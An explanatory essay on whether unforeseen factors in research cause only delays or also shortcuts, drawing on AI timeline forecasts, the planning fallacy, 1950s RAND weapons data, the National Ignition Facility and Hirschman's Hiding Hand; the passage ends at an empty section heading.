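# Unknown unknowns in research: only obstacles, or shortcuts too?

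## What are unknown unknowns, and why does their direction matter?

An unknown unknown is a factor that affects how a project turns out but that the forecaster has not thought of. A known unknown is one the forecaster has thought of, but whose size is uncertain. Unknown unknowns can slow research down or speed it up. For example, a method from outside the plan, or just a bigger machine, can remove a difficulty that everyone expected to spend years on. People who forecast research usually allow for unknown unknowns by adding a few years, as if whatever they have missed could only cause delay. Forecasters disagree about whether shortcuts are common enough to change a date.

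Suppose a small company wants to sell a blood test for a disease. Its plan has five steps: find a molecule in the blood that marks the disease, build a chemical test for it, try the test on stored samples, run a trial with patients, and get the regulator's approval. The managers allow a year for each step, so they forecast an arrival time (the time from the forecast until the company reaches its goal) of five years. They know that recruiting patients could take six months or eighteen, so recruitment is a known unknown. None of them has considered that the only supplier of a key chemical might go bankrupt, or that a university laboratory might publish a general method that finds marker molecules in an afternoon. Both are unknown unknowns, and the new method would save the company most of a year.

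The managers took the inside view, which means they imagined the steps of their own project and added up the times. With the outside view, they would have started from the record of similar projects, say the last thirty blood tests to reach the market, or from a measured trend. The inside view is prone to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when one knows that similar projects ran late. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made a joke of the same problem in Hofstadter's law, which states that a task takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Taken literally, the law has no finite solution, since every allowance calls for another. In practice, forecasters treat it as a reason to predict later dates, but they disagree about how much later.

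A single date also leaves out most of what a forecaster believes. A fuller forecast spreads probability over the possible arrival times. Its median is the time by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. Its tails are the small probabilities of arrival much earlier or much later than that. The late tail can extend further than the early one, because a project can overrun by decades but cannot finish before it starts.

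Progress can also be insight-driven, meaning that it depends on an idea nobody has yet, or scale-driven, meaning that it comes from increasing a measurable input such as computing power, data or cumulative production. If the company only has to screen more molecules than anyone has screened before, and screening gets cheaper every year, its first step is scale-driven and someone can estimate roughly when it will happen. If nobody knows what kind of molecule to look for, the step is insight-driven and there is no trend from which to estimate a date.

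### The 2023 dispute over Hofstadter's law

In *AI Timelines* (November 2023), Oliver Habryka brought together three people who had each spent at least hundreds of hours on the question of when AI will transform the world. He asked them when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The median estimate was 4 years for Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, 13 years for Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, and 40 years for Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch. According to the philosopher Toby Ord, Erdil has since brought his estimate forward to 2045.

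Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model, which estimates how much computing power it takes to train such a system and when somebody will have that much. Erdil gave the model even odds of capturing all or most of what matters. He said he would agree with Cotra if he took it as basically right. So the 27-year gap between Erdil and Cotra comes largely from what Erdil allowed for outside the model.

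Cotra complained that Kokotajlo kept describing a scenario she found sensible, and to which she gave about half the probability he did, but on a timetable that left "little room for Hofstadter's law". Erdil said the same pattern held between himself and Cotra. Each forecaster with a longer timeline thought the one with the next shorter timeline had not allowed enough time for delays.

Kokotajlo suggested that their real disagreement was over the form of the correction. The other two seemed to treat Hofstadter's law as a multiplier on the whole waiting time, while for him it was "more like 'add three years.'" The other side agreed, and replied that multiplying is the right way to lengthen any estimate and that adding looks bad without a strong reason specific to the field.

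For near dates, it hardly matters whether we double the forecast or add three years, since three years becomes six either way. For a date twenty years off, doubling gives forty and adding gives twenty-three. Even with doubling, Hofstadter's law can account for only part of the gap between the participants. Doubling Kokotajlo's four years gives eight, well short of Cotra's thirteen, and reaching Erdil's forty requires multiplying by ten.

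Kokotajlo defended adding years by arguing that Hofstadter's law is basically the planning fallacy, which affects forecasts made by imagining a series of steps but not forecasts that extend a trend. Nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, from today onwards because things take longer than expected. He thought the scenarios in which AI arrives soon resemble plans, while those in which it arrives late resemble extrapolations, so he multiplied the time only in the early ones. He could easily picture AI arriving in 2025, two years away, but he knew from experience that things take longer than he pictures, so he doubled the two years and got 2027. He was open to moving a few years later still, but found it very implausible that the law should add fifteen.

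He had recently made a mistake of his own. For three years, he said, he had assumed that if a fastest way to build such a system existed, at least one company would pursue it eagerly. None had, and he blamed his error partly on the planning fallacy. He concluded that the system would take a few years longer, but saw no reason to think it would need vastly more computing power than he had supposed.

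The argument about trends is reasonable because a line through decades of chip data already includes the effects of failed processes, late machines and lucky inventions. A forecaster who extends it has therefore accounted for an average year's surprises, good and bad, while the managers with the five-step plan have accounted for none. But the line doesn't show how far along it the goal lies. Kokotajlo centred his estimate of the computing power needed a few powers of ten below Cotra's. Neither could get that figure from a trend, so both used judgement, which is open to the bias that Kokotajlo wanted to attribute only to plans.

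The same issue came up in April 2025 over *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues whose forecast runs through five milestones to artificial superintelligence. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical essay, lists Hofstadter's law among its reasons to expect later dates, because the law is likely to apply to a fairly simple set of milestones for such a complex project. The forecasters fitted a curve to past scores for the first milestone, a high score on a set of AI research tasks. They relied mostly on judgement for the later ones, estimating how long human researchers would need without help from AI (19 years for one milestone, 95 for another) and how much AI systems would speed up the work. One of the forecasters replied that the criticism was reasonable to the extent that their method resembled planning, and wanted to think more about how much it did. That response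 seems right, because a forecast can combine trends with planning, and the correction for planning applies only to the planning part.

### Surprises that block and surprises that help

Hofstadter's law concerns only delays. Erdil had a broader reason for his long forecast. He found it quite plausible that the compute-based models were missing something important, even though any particular candidate was unlikely to be it. This is a clear example of an unknown unknown. He took it as a reason for later dates because he saw no other clear path to the goal if scaling up computation failed. In that case, he assumed the kind of long wait that is appropriate for a technology nobody has a concrete plan to build.

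Cotra read the evidence differently. She said one could have started with even odds on two pictures: that AI would become more and more interesting as computing power grew, or that it would stay dull because it needed deep insights that computing power does not help anyone get. Observing the world should then move one a long way towards the first picture. Erdil agreed with that shift but not with the conclusion Cotra drew from it. He expected more computing power to make AI more interesting even if it would never be enough to reach the goal, so he could not tell from the progress of recent years whether it would be enough.

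In the comments under the dialogue, collected on the profile page *All of davidconrad's Comments + Replies*, davidconrad admitted to adding fudge factors to forecasts for unknown unknowns and wondered whether such adjustments belonged in an extrapolation from computing power at all. Kokotajlo replied that unknown unknowns and Hofstadter's law are different phenomena. He argued that unknown unknowns should make people spread out their forecasts, putting more probability on both late and early dates than they naively would, because there are unknown accelerants as well as unknown blockers. He wrote that many people make only the late adjustment, which he called "a huge mistake".

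The reader, davidconrad, replied that in civil engineering and in bringing consumer products to market, the unknown unknowns had disproportionately been blockers. In Moore's law and the steady improvement of solar panels, they looked evenly balanced, or even weighted towards help. Kokotajlo did not address what makes a field go one way or the other. He replied that bridges and products are exactly where the planning fallacy applies, so davidconrad had experienced the planning fallacy, which is a fact "about our methods of forecasting" and not about the world.

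Neither of them had counted anything. The report from the two trades is one person's recollection. The contrast with chips and solar panels compares people's plans with measured trends, so the forecasting method changes along with the field, which supports Kokotajlo's reply. But his reply doesn't rule out that construction has both optimistic planners and more unexpected obstacles than shortcuts. A history of late bridges would look much the same whether optimism was the only cause or the obstacles contributed too.

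### Three claims that need three corrections

The exchange conflates three claims: that forecasters are biased, that more surprises in a given field delay research than help it (or the reverse), and that uncertainty should widen a forecast's range. Any of these can be true without the others, and each calls for a different change to the forecast.

The blood-test plan shows how much these corrections differ. Suppose the managers put 80% of their probability between 3.3 and 7.5 years, a factor of 1.5 either side of their five-year median. The table applies each correction in turn. Where a correction widens a side of the forecast, the factor on that side rises from 1.5 to 2. The figures assume a lognormal curve, on which finishing in less than half the median time is as likely as taking more than twice the median. In the two rows where only one side is widened, each half of the forecast follows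 its own lognormal curve.

| Correction | Median | Chance of arrival within 3 years | Chance of taking over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 5% | 1% |
| Multiply by 1.6, for a biased forecaster | 8 years | under 1% | 24% |
| Stretch the late side, where obstacles dominate | 5 years | 5% | 10% |
| Stretch the early side, where shortcuts dominate | 5 years | 17% | 1% |
| Stretch both sides, for plain uncertainty | 5 years | 17% | 10% |

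Correcting a bias shifts the whole forecast, and the size of the shift should come from the forecaster's own record. If these managers' earlier projects took 1.6 times as long as planned, they should multiply their new estimate by 1.6. Past projects of different lengths could settle whether to add a fixed delay or multiply the estimate. Adding is right if the two-year and ten-year plans both ran about three years over, and multiplying is right if both ran over by the same proportion. The correction applies only to forecasts made with the method that produced the error. Managers who switch to forecasting from the record of the last thirty blood tests should drop it, or they will count the same delays twice.

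Lopsided surprises are a property of the field, so they matter to every forecaster, even one with no bias. The table holds the median at five years to keep this claim separate from the first, as if the managers had placed their midpoint correctly and misjudged only how far the outcome might stray from it. Evidence for the claim would be a tally of past surprises in the field that counts help as carefully as harm. A list of late projects isn't enough, because it mixes the field's obstacles with the planners' optimism. One way to separate the two is to forecast the same projects from the outside view. If those forecasts have their medians about right while the projects finish later than the managers predicted, the managers' method was at fault.

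Even when surprises balance exactly in the lognormal sense, late misses are bigger in years than early ones. With both sides stretched, the 80% range runs from 2.5 to 10 years around a median of 5, so a project at the early edge arrives 2.5 years before the median and one at the late edge arrives 5 years after it. The average arrival time rises from about 5.3 years to 5.8, while the median doesn't change. Somebody who remembers delays by their length will wrongly conclude that the field mostly produces obstacles.

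Forecasters can widen a range without taking a view about direction. They need only accept that their list of factors is incomplete, and they can decide how much to widen by checking how often past outcomes fell outside forecasters' ranges. Kokotajlo's advice in the comments matches the bottom row of the table, and the mistake he complained of matches the row that stretches only the late side. His argument shows that some early probability is missing from such forecasts. It doesn't show that we should stretch the early side as much as the late one, because we can't infer how many unknown accelerants there are, or how much time they save, from the fact that they exist.

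The distinction also applies to Cotra's remark that, when the choice is between four years and more than four, doubt on any point pushes towards more and has little room to push the other way. Her examples were weaknesses of AI systems at the time, such as learning poorly from a few examples and behaving erratically on strange inputs, and the slow work of making a capable system useful. Those are known unknowns on a particular path, and doubt about them does make arrival within four years less likely. Asked why the point should hold for four years and not for twenty, she said that applying it to twenty would not be insane, but that there are many more examples of big, difficult, society-wide changes over twenty years than over four.

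General uncertainty about the whole forecast behaves differently, because its effect depends on the median. Widening the forecast makes arrival within four years less likely if the median is two years, but more likely if it is thirteen. With the thirteen-year median, on the same kind of curve, stretching the 80% range from a factor of two either side to a factor of three raises the chance of arrival within four years from about 1.5% to 8%.

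## Why would hidden difficulties make research late more often than early?

The managers with the five-year plan for a blood test could run late even if they had estimated every step without bias. The reasons include how projects fit together, which plans people choose, and which problems they look at afterwards.

### Missing steps, slow parts and lost head starts

The simplest cause of delay is a step that nobody put in the plan. Suppose the regulator requires an eight-month study of the shelf life of the test's chemicals. The managers allowed no time for that study, so it can only add to the total. If the plan omits three possible steps, each eight months long and with a 30% chance of proving necessary, the company has about a two in three chance of needing at least one, and the average overrun is about seven months. Planning a step that proves unnecessary does save time, but a five-step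 plan has at most five steps to drop, and any number could be missing from it.

Many goals also need several parts at once, so a part that is finished early has to wait for the last one. Suppose the test needs five components, which five teams develop in parallel, and each team has even odds of finishing by the end of year two. If the teams' chances are independent, the chance that all five finish by then is 1 in 32. For even odds on the complete test, each team would need an 87% chance. If each team's finishing time follows the same kind of curve as before, with 80% of the probability within a factor of 1.5 either side of two years, the complete test has even odds of being ready by about 2.9 years, although each team's median is two.

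This result depends heavily on the teams' finishing times being independent. If a shared factor, such as the company's funding, speeds up or slows down all five teams, the chance of having everything by year two rises back towards one half.

Teams that work one after another can also lose the time they save by finishing early. Suppose each of the five steps is equally likely to take nine, twelve or fifteen months. If every team starts the moment the previous one finishes, the project has a 40% chance of finishing early and a 40% chance of finishing late. But if each team has other work until its booked start, as a clinic running a patient trial might, it can start late but never early. The project's chance of finishing late then rises to 60%, and its chance of finishing early drops to 14%. On average the project overruns by nearly three months, even though each step takes as long on average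 as the managers planned.

Slow parts and lost head starts delay the project no matter who makes the forecast, but neither is an unknown unknown. A manager who knows the odds for each component can multiply them and forecast 2.9 years without any allowance for the unforeseen. Only the missing step is an unknown unknown, and whether it gets missed depends partly on the forecaster. Someone who had taken a test through approval before might have listed the shelf study.

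### Choosing the route that looks fastest

Planners usually pick a plan from several candidates, and picking the one that looks fastest tends to make their estimate too low, even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose there are three routes to a goal, each of which would really take ten years. The planners' estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of three years. They choose the route with the lowest estimate. The lowest of three such estimates falls 0.85 standard deviations below the truth on average, so the chosen route looks as if it will take about 7.5 years. It actually takes ten, so the project runs about two and a half years late on average.

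Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect for decisions in general in *The Optimizer's Curse*. People choose the option with the highest estimated value and are then disappointed by it. The effect grows with the number of options. If there were thirty routes and each would take ten years, the lowest estimate would average about four years.

The effect is weaker when the routes really differ. If they would take 7, 10 and 13 years, the planners pick the fastest one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.54 standard deviations, or about 1.6 years. If they would take 4, 10 and 16 years, it falls to about eight months. The original paper gave 0.22 standard deviations instead of 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected it after a reader alerted them to an error in the figures, which they traced to their simulation.

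Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian, which here means pulling each estimate towards the time that such routes usually take. The less accurate the estimates are, the further the planners should pull them. If the true times of comparable routes vary around ten years by as much as the estimates err, the planners should move each estimate halfway towards ten years, so 7.5 years becomes 8.75. This adds the outside view to an inside-view estimate.

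The optimizer's curse comes from how the planners select a route, not from how hard the research is. It disappears if there was only one route, or if they chose the route before anyone estimated how long it would take. It also doesn't apply in the same way if the planners can run all three routes at once, because whichever finishes first then sets the date.

### Why open problems look slow

Observers also select for slow problems when they survey open ones, because slow problems stay open longer. This weakens a common argument for expecting delay, which cites famous problems that researchers have failed to solve for decades.

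Suppose a field poses new problems at a steady rate, and half of them take one year to solve while half take nineteen. After nineteen years, 95% of the open problems at any time are slow ones. Open problems therefore take about 18 years to solve on average, although the average for all the problems ever posed is ten. A list of solved problems can mislead in the opposite direction, because ten years after the field began it would contain only quick ones.

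So the existence of old, unsolved problems is poor evidence that surprises in research mostly cause delay. In this example, half of all problems are solved within a year, and the survey of open problems includes few of them. The selection does matter when forecasting a problem already on the list, because a problem picked at random from the open ones has a 10% chance of being solved within a year, compared with 50% for a newly posed one. Forecasters should therefore expect a longer wait for an old problem than for a newly set goal.

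### Weapons development in the 1950s

A fairer test needs early written forecasts and a record of what happened afterwards. The RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, assembled such records in the 1950s. *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (Marshall and Meckling, 1962), a study from 1959, compared early estimates for military aircraft and missiles with later results.

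Marshall and Meckling had dates for ten systems, and all ten were late. The delays ran from about four months to five years and averaged two years. Actual times were 1.1 to 2.5 times the predicted times, and 1.5 times on average. If each system had been as likely to be early as late, independently of the others, the chance of all ten being late would have been about 1 in 1,000. Marshall and Meckling chose dates that made the errors as small as was reasonable, and they checked that none of the ten had slipped because its planned funding was cut. They added that other studies with many more systems tended to agree.

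We can't tell from the ten systems whether to correct a forecast by adding a fixed number of years or by multiplying its length. The delays and ratios imply that the original plans were roughly two to six years long. That range is too narrow, and the ratios are too heavily rounded, to distinguish a fixed delay from a proportional one.

The cost data cover 22 systems. Two analysts separately adjusted the data for inflation and for reductions in production runs. After adjustment, the latest estimate of production cost averaged 2.4 times the earliest on one analyst's figures and 3.2 times on the other's. Technical experts also sorted the systems by the size of the technical advance each was meant to achieve.

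| Technical advance sought | Cost ratio, first analyst | Cost ratio, second analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Medium | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Large | 5.0 | 3.4 |

By the second analyst's figures, five of the 22 systems cost less than first estimated, including two that sought a large advance. But on average, the systems cost much more than estimated, and the overrun tended to be larger for more ambitious projects.

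Marshall and Meckling thought that engineers could price a fixed design fairly well, and that most of the error in their estimates came from later changes to the design. They describe a development programme that was expected to need fifteen test articles but needed forty-five, and a guidance system that was expected to weigh a few hundred pounds but weighed a ton. This looks like the missing-step mechanism, since the planners had priced only the work on their list, which left out some of what was needed.

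They were puzzled that so much of the error was bias and so little was scatter, and they partly blamed incentives. Contractors wanted the work, the military wanted its budget, and the penalties for optimism were small, because most contracts covered whatever the contractor spent. The optimizer's curse, which nobody had named yet, may be another part of the explanation. If officials tend to pick the proposals that look cheapest and quickest, the chosen estimates will be too low on average even if the estimates as a whole are unbiased, and this bias should be largest where the scatter is largest. Missiles had both the widest scatter and the largest average overrun. But exaggeration would produce the same pattern, since it is easier to exaggerate about a missile than about a cargo plane, so we can't tell the two explanations apart from these data.

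These figures also may not apply well to research. Marshall and Meckling studied "operational development", which means turning ideas that engineers have already tested into useful equipment, such as a jet aircraft but not the first jet engine. New ideas have little chance to remove difficulties in such projects, so the sample would understate helpful surprises if they are common in research. The military also let dates slip rather than accept lower performance. Researchers who can settle for a weaker result may keep closer to their schedule.

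### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is closer to actual research. Its physicists fire 192 laser beams into a small gold cylinder, whose walls give off X-rays. The X-rays blast away the outside of a peppercorn-sized capsule, and the rest implodes, squeezing a layer of frozen hydrogen until its atoms fuse. The goal was ignition, which the programme defined as fusion releasing at least as much energy as the laser puts in.

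Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility likely to miss target success date again* (2012) reports that the building itself was finished in 2009 instead of 2002. An audit for Congress, GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000), blamed poor management at the laboratory and weak government oversight. The programme then aimed for ignition by the end of fiscal year 2010, and later by the end of fiscal year 2012 (September 2012). NIF reached it in December 2022, nearly fourteen years after construction ended. That was about four times the three and a half years allowed by the later target. The worst of the ten RAND systems took 2.5 times as long as predicted.

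Some of that delay came from work needed before the real experiments could start. According to the *Review of the National Ignition Campaign 2009-2012*, the finished facility lacked almost all of the instruments and infrastructure that ignition experiments required, and installing and testing them took up about half of the campaign's first three years. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2010) found that officials had moved some necessary tasks, such as building concrete doors to protect staff from radiation, out of the construction project and into the later campaign. Officials knew about these tasks, but moving them made the end of construction look closer to ignition than it was.

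The larger delay came from the physics. *The Development of Indirect Drive ICF*, a 2007 presentation by the programme's chief scientist, explained that the team expected success because they had three decades of experiments on smaller lasers and simulation codes checked against those experiments. The JASON group, an outside panel of scientists who advise the US government, had already judged in 2005 that ignition by 2010 was unlikely. The 2010 audit warned of two of the main dangers. Hot gas inside the cylinder could deflect the laser light, and instabilities could spoil the implosion.

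Ignition experiments began in June 2011. A year later, the Department of Energy's *External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (2012) reported that simulation codes had predicted ignition, or at least substantial heating of the fuel by fusion, but that neither had occurred. The experiments had reached 0.1 on a scale where 1 corresponds to a megajoule of fusion energy. Reviewers praised the laser, the targets and the measurements, and attributed the failure to capsules that didn't behave as the codes had predicted.

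One error in the codes was in the X-ray drive that pushes on the capsule. Physicists found it by timing the shock waves and tracking the shell as it moved inwards, and they needed a correction of up to 60% to make the simulations match these measurements. Shortly before the review, a better description of how the shell material responds to pressure cut the correction to about 20%, which nobody had yet explained.

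Material from the shell was also mixing into the fuel. Physicists found this by measuring extra X-rays from the hot centre, which were strongest in the shots that produced the fewest neutrons. They then put traces of germanium and copper at known depths in the shell and looked for their X-ray signatures in the hot fuel. The results pointed to instabilities growing on the shell's outer surface. The neutron yield fell sharply when the shell imploded faster than about 300 kilometres per second, but the design called for 370. The designers had assumed that the X-rays could burn the shell down to 0.28 milligrams before mixing became a problem, but it became one at 0.40.

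The third discrepancy was in the shape of the compressed fuel. Neutron detectors at new positions around the chamber suggested that the fuel was denser at the poles. X-ray images had not revealed this because they show the hot centre, not the cold fuel around it. *Numerical Modeling of the Sensitivity of X-Ray Driven Implosions to Low-Mode Flux* (2012) also showed in simulations that one pattern of distortion can look like another in X-ray images, but it did not claim that the first pattern explained the poor results.

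Clark, Hinkel and colleagues (2012), in *Detailed Implosion Modeling of DT-Layered Experiments on the National Ignition Facility*, tried to include every effect they knew of and believed important. Even with the drive adjusted to fit the measurements, their simulations usually produced five to ten times as many neutrons as the real experiments. One effect they included was that of the "tent", a plastic film about a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick that holds the capsule in place. They modelled it by slightly thickening the shell where the film touched it, and concluded that it had only a very minor effect on the final shape.

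Three years later, the tent was suspected of being a major cause. X-ray pictures taken during the implosion had shown marks from it, and a simulation fine enough to resolve it showed much more damage than earlier approximations had. In *Three-dimensional simulations of low foot and high foot implosion experiments*, Clark, Weber and colleagues (2015) concluded that instabilities on the shell's surface were the main cause of the 2012 failures, especially the instability started by the tent. With the improved model of the tent, the spikes that reached the hot fuel were three to four times as large as in their previous simulations.

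By then the physicists had strengthened the early part of the laser pulse, which made the shell more stable but compressed the fuel less. According to Edwards (2014), the aim was an implosion that the team understood and that performed close to the simulations. Neutron yields rose by up to a factor of ten, and uneven X-rays became the main limit. The most powerful shot that Clark and colleagues examined fell short of expectations, possibly because of a fault that nobody would have allowed for in a schedule. The capsule had sagged near its filling tube, and they believed that the ultraviolet light used to set the glue had melted the shell.

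Most of the obstacles that delayed NIF were not unknown unknowns in the strict sense. The auditors had described the instabilities before the campaign's first ignition attempt, and the tent was already in the model. The forecasters misjudged the size of these effects because they relied on codes they had tested on smaller lasers. The sagging capsule is a better example of something nobody had thought of. NIF was also late because ignition requires a strong push, clean fuel and an even shape all at once, so fixing one problem left the others in the way. People discuss NIF partly because it was so late, so we can't use it to estimate how often research projects go this way.

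Some reviewers who knew about the failure still underestimated how long ignition would take. In 2012, none of the reviewers thought it likely by the end of that year, but several were optimistic that it would come within a few years, and it took ten.

The reviewers also thought the gap between the codes and the experiments was the most important problem to address. According to *Resolving discrepancies in bang-time predictions for indirect-drive ICF experiments on the NIF* (2025), the facility now reaches ignition routinely, but physicists still have to weaken the drive in their simulations to get the timing right, and the codes are "not yet truly predictive". Although the codes couldn't predict a new design from scratch, they were critical to achieving ignition because they could guide small changes from one experiment to the next.

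## How can something nobody foresaw save time?

NIF's physicists ran late because they had underestimated the difficulties, but they also improved their results with changes that weren't in the original plan, such as a stronger start to the laser pulse. The economist Albert Hirschman suggested in *The principle of the hiding hand* (1967) that unforeseen difficulties and unforeseen improvements tend to come together.

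### The Hiding Hand

One of his examples was a paper mill on the Karnaphuli river in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh, which opened in 1953 to use the bamboo forests upstream. In its seventh year, the mill lost about 85% of its raw material when a variety of bamboo that flowers only once every 50 to 70 years flowered and died. People knew that flowering kills bamboo, but not that the dead stems would fall apart on their way down the river or that new shoots would need several years to reach a usable size.

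The managers imported pulp at first, which was expensive. Then they set up an organisation to collect bamboo from villages across the province. They also cut other timber nearby and started research on fast-growing species that might partly replace bamboo. Hirschman thought the mill might end up with a more varied supply than its planners had intended.

Hirschman suspected a general principle behind such cases. "Creativity always comes as a surprise to us," he wrote, so people can't count on it and they underestimate their ability to solve problems. If they foresaw every difficulty, they would turn down projects they could complete. Underestimating the difficulties too makes up for underestimating themselves, and gets them to start. He called this the Hiding Hand, a play on Adam Smith's invisible hand.

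The trouble has to appear late enough for people to feel committed. Hirschman compared two colonial projects that began in East Africa at the same time and met similar financial difficulties. Administrators abandoned the first, a scheme to grow groundnuts, after only a few years. The second was a hydroelectric station at Owen Falls in Uganda, where the expected industrial boom never came. Its managers couldn't easily abandon the dam, so they built transmission lines to Kenya and smaller Ugandan towns and found new customers.

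None of this makes a project finish early. Hirschman's irrigation project in Peru and his pasture project in Uruguay both suffered long delays. In Peru, officials reconsidered what kind of farming to promote and turned the scheme into a model for small family farms, which improved the result but didn't deliver it sooner. The Hiding Hand saves time only in comparison with never starting. A field whose members think their problems are easier than they are will attempt more of them, and some attempts will succeed. But projects will still repeatedly finish later than planned.

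### The test on 2,062 projects

Hirschman had studied only 11 projects, and he admitted privately that he had wanted to emphasise unexpected successes. Bent Flyvbjerg, in *The Fallacy of Beneficial Ignorance* (2016), tested the principle on 2,062 infrastructure projects from 104 countries, including dams, railways, roads and power plants. He compared the actual construction cost with the estimate when the decision to build was made. To measure benefits, he usually compared the first year's use, such as passengers carried or power generated, with the forecast.

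Flyvbjerg reasoned that if ingenuity usually rescues projects, benefits should exceed their estimates by more than costs do. Instead, costs averaged 1.39 times the estimate and benefits only 0.9 times. If the Hiding Hand principle were true, figures this unfavourable to it would turn up in fewer than one in 10,000 samples (p < 0.0001). In 80% of projects, extra benefits did not outweigh extra costs. He called these the Malevolent Hiding Hand, and the other 20% the Benevolent one. He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the same case in *The principle of the malevolent hiding hand* (2017), treating Hirschman's phenomenon as a rare exception.

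Those shares are based on only 327 of the 2,062 projects, the ones for which Flyvbjerg had both the cost and the benefit. A project can't be placed in either group without both figures.

Ika (2018), in *Beneficial or Detrimental Ignorance*, replied that Flyvbjerg had refuted a straw man. Hirschman had meant his principle as a challenge to judging projects by cost-benefit calculation, so Ika found it ironic that Flyvbjerg used such a calculation to refute him. Ika also objected that the calculation left out later costs and benefits, side effects, and the problem-solving that Hirschman cared about. He sorted 161 World Bank projects by whether they were managed well and whether they eventually succeeded, and found that the Hiding Hand prevailed.

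In *A Test of Hirschman's Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects*, Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins (2023) adapted Ika's method to 43 dams. They counted a dam as rescued if it went well over budget but its lifetime benefits still exceeded its costs.

| Test | How the projects were judged | Benevolent | Malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flyvbjerg | Construction cost against first-year use | 20% | 80% |
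| Ika | Management against eventual success | 13% | 3.1% |
| Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins | Construction cost against lifetime value | 33% | 21% |

The last two rows don't add up to 100% because projects without management trouble or a large overrun fall into neither group.

Much of the disagreement comes from different measures of success. The dams Flyvbjerg studied cost 1.96 times their estimates on average and delivered 0.89 times the expected benefit. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins valued forty years of electricity by the cost of the fossil-fuel plants it replaced, and got average ratios of 1.55 for cost and 1.81 for benefit. Their sample may also contain better-planned dams, since the World Bank checks its projects carefully. Neither method measures ingenuity, and a dam whose expected benefits far exceed its expected costs can go over budget and still be worth building without anyone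 having a clever idea. Flyvbjerg's method also classes a project as malevolent if its costs run 20% over and its benefits 10% over, even if it was an excellent investment.

In *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, a reply to his critics, Flyvbjerg accepted that the Hiding Hand exists in a fifth of projects and denied only that it is typical. That is a reasonable conclusion about infrastructure, but it can't settle a question about research time. The tests compare costs with benefits, and a railway that attracts twice the expected passengers may still have opened five years late. Infrastructure projects also leave little room for the most helpful kind of surprise, in which someone else reaches the goal first by another method. That can happen when the goal is a blood test for a disease, which any laboratory in the world might develop, but not when the goal is to build a particular railway.

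The data do support the narrower warning that a team committed to one design shouldn't count on later ingenuity to make up for its overruns.

### Every step must work, but only one route must

A route is one complete way of reaching a goal, made of steps that must all succeed. If the steps happen one after another, a route takes the total time of its steps. The goal is reached when the fastest route finishes, so the time to reach it is the shortest of these totals.

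Suppose the company's route to a blood test takes five years, and a university is working on a different test that will take seven. If the company discovers an extra step that takes eight months, patients wait five years and eight months for a test. If the extra step takes four years, the company needs nine years, but patients get the university's test after seven, so their wait grows by two years instead of four.

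Now suppose that someone finds a third route. If it takes three years, the test arrives two years sooner. If it takes ten, nothing changes, because people can ignore a slow route. An unknown route can therefore bring the test forward but not delay it, whereas an unknown step can only lengthen the route it belongs to. Finding out that a planned step is unnecessary counts as finding a new route without that step.

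Kokotajlo wanted forecasters to allow for accelerants, including unknown routes. Hidden steps can lengthen these routes too, so a newly found one may save less time than people expect.

The essay *Technology Forecasting* makes a general argument against pessimists who find one step that looks impossible and conclude that the technology will fail. They would need to show that every alternative fails too. A skeptic could correctly have said that the Wright brothers' method would never reproduce the flight of a bird. That was no reason to think people wouldn't fly, and engineers later found several other ways, including jets, rockets and helicopters. The essay makes an exception for goals that a law of physics rules out, because no alternative could work.

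Nearly all its examples are successes, though. A list of goals that people reached by an unexpected route leaves out the goals nobody has reached yet, so we can't use it to estimate how often such routes turn up.

### How much difference do extra routes make?

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the goal is still unreached after t years. With several routes, the goal is unreached only if every route is unfinished. If the routes are independent, S(t) is the product of their survival functions.

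If the probability that a route has not arrived after t years is S(t) = 1/(1 + t/8), the median arrival time is eight years, because S(8) = 1/2. The 90th percentile, the time by which arrival is 90% likely, is 72 years, because S(72) = 1/10. This curve can arise when nobody knows a problem's yearly chance of being solved. It has a heavy tail, which means it eventually falls more slowly than any exponential, so very long waits still have a meaningful probability.

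With four independent routes of this kind, the survival function is the original raised to the fourth power, 1/(1 + t/8)⁴. It falls to 1/2 when 1 + t/8 equals the fourth root of 2, about 1.19, so the median is about 1.5 years. It falls to 1/10 when 1 + t/8 equals the fourth root of 10, about 1.78, which happens at about 6.2 years.

| Independent routes | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 72 years |
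| 2 | 3.3 years | 17 years |
| 4 | 1.5 years | 6.2 years |

The second route alone cuts the median by nearly five years and the 90th percentile by 55 years. A forecaster who knows of one route but has missed three others will be far too pessimistic, even if their estimate for the known route is perfect.

The psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel found evidence that people make errors in this direction. *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973) reports her experiment, in which participants saw two gambles at a time and chose one to bet on. The simplest gamble was to draw a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. A harder-looking one was to draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which only 10% were red. A third was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag in which 90% were red. Players put each marble back before the next draw.

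The single draw wins 50% of the time, seven reds in a row 48%, and at least one red in seven draws 52%. But most people preferred seven in a row to the single draw, and the single draw to at least one red in seven. They overestimated the chance that every event in a series would happen, and underestimated the chance that at least one would.

Every step in a project plan has to work, but when a field has several routes to the same goal, only one has to work. So the same person could easily underestimate how long their own project will take and overestimate how long it will take for anyone to reach the goal. Bar-Hillel's gambles had fixed odds that differed by only two percentage points, so we can't use them to estimate how large either error is in research.

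### When extra routes help less

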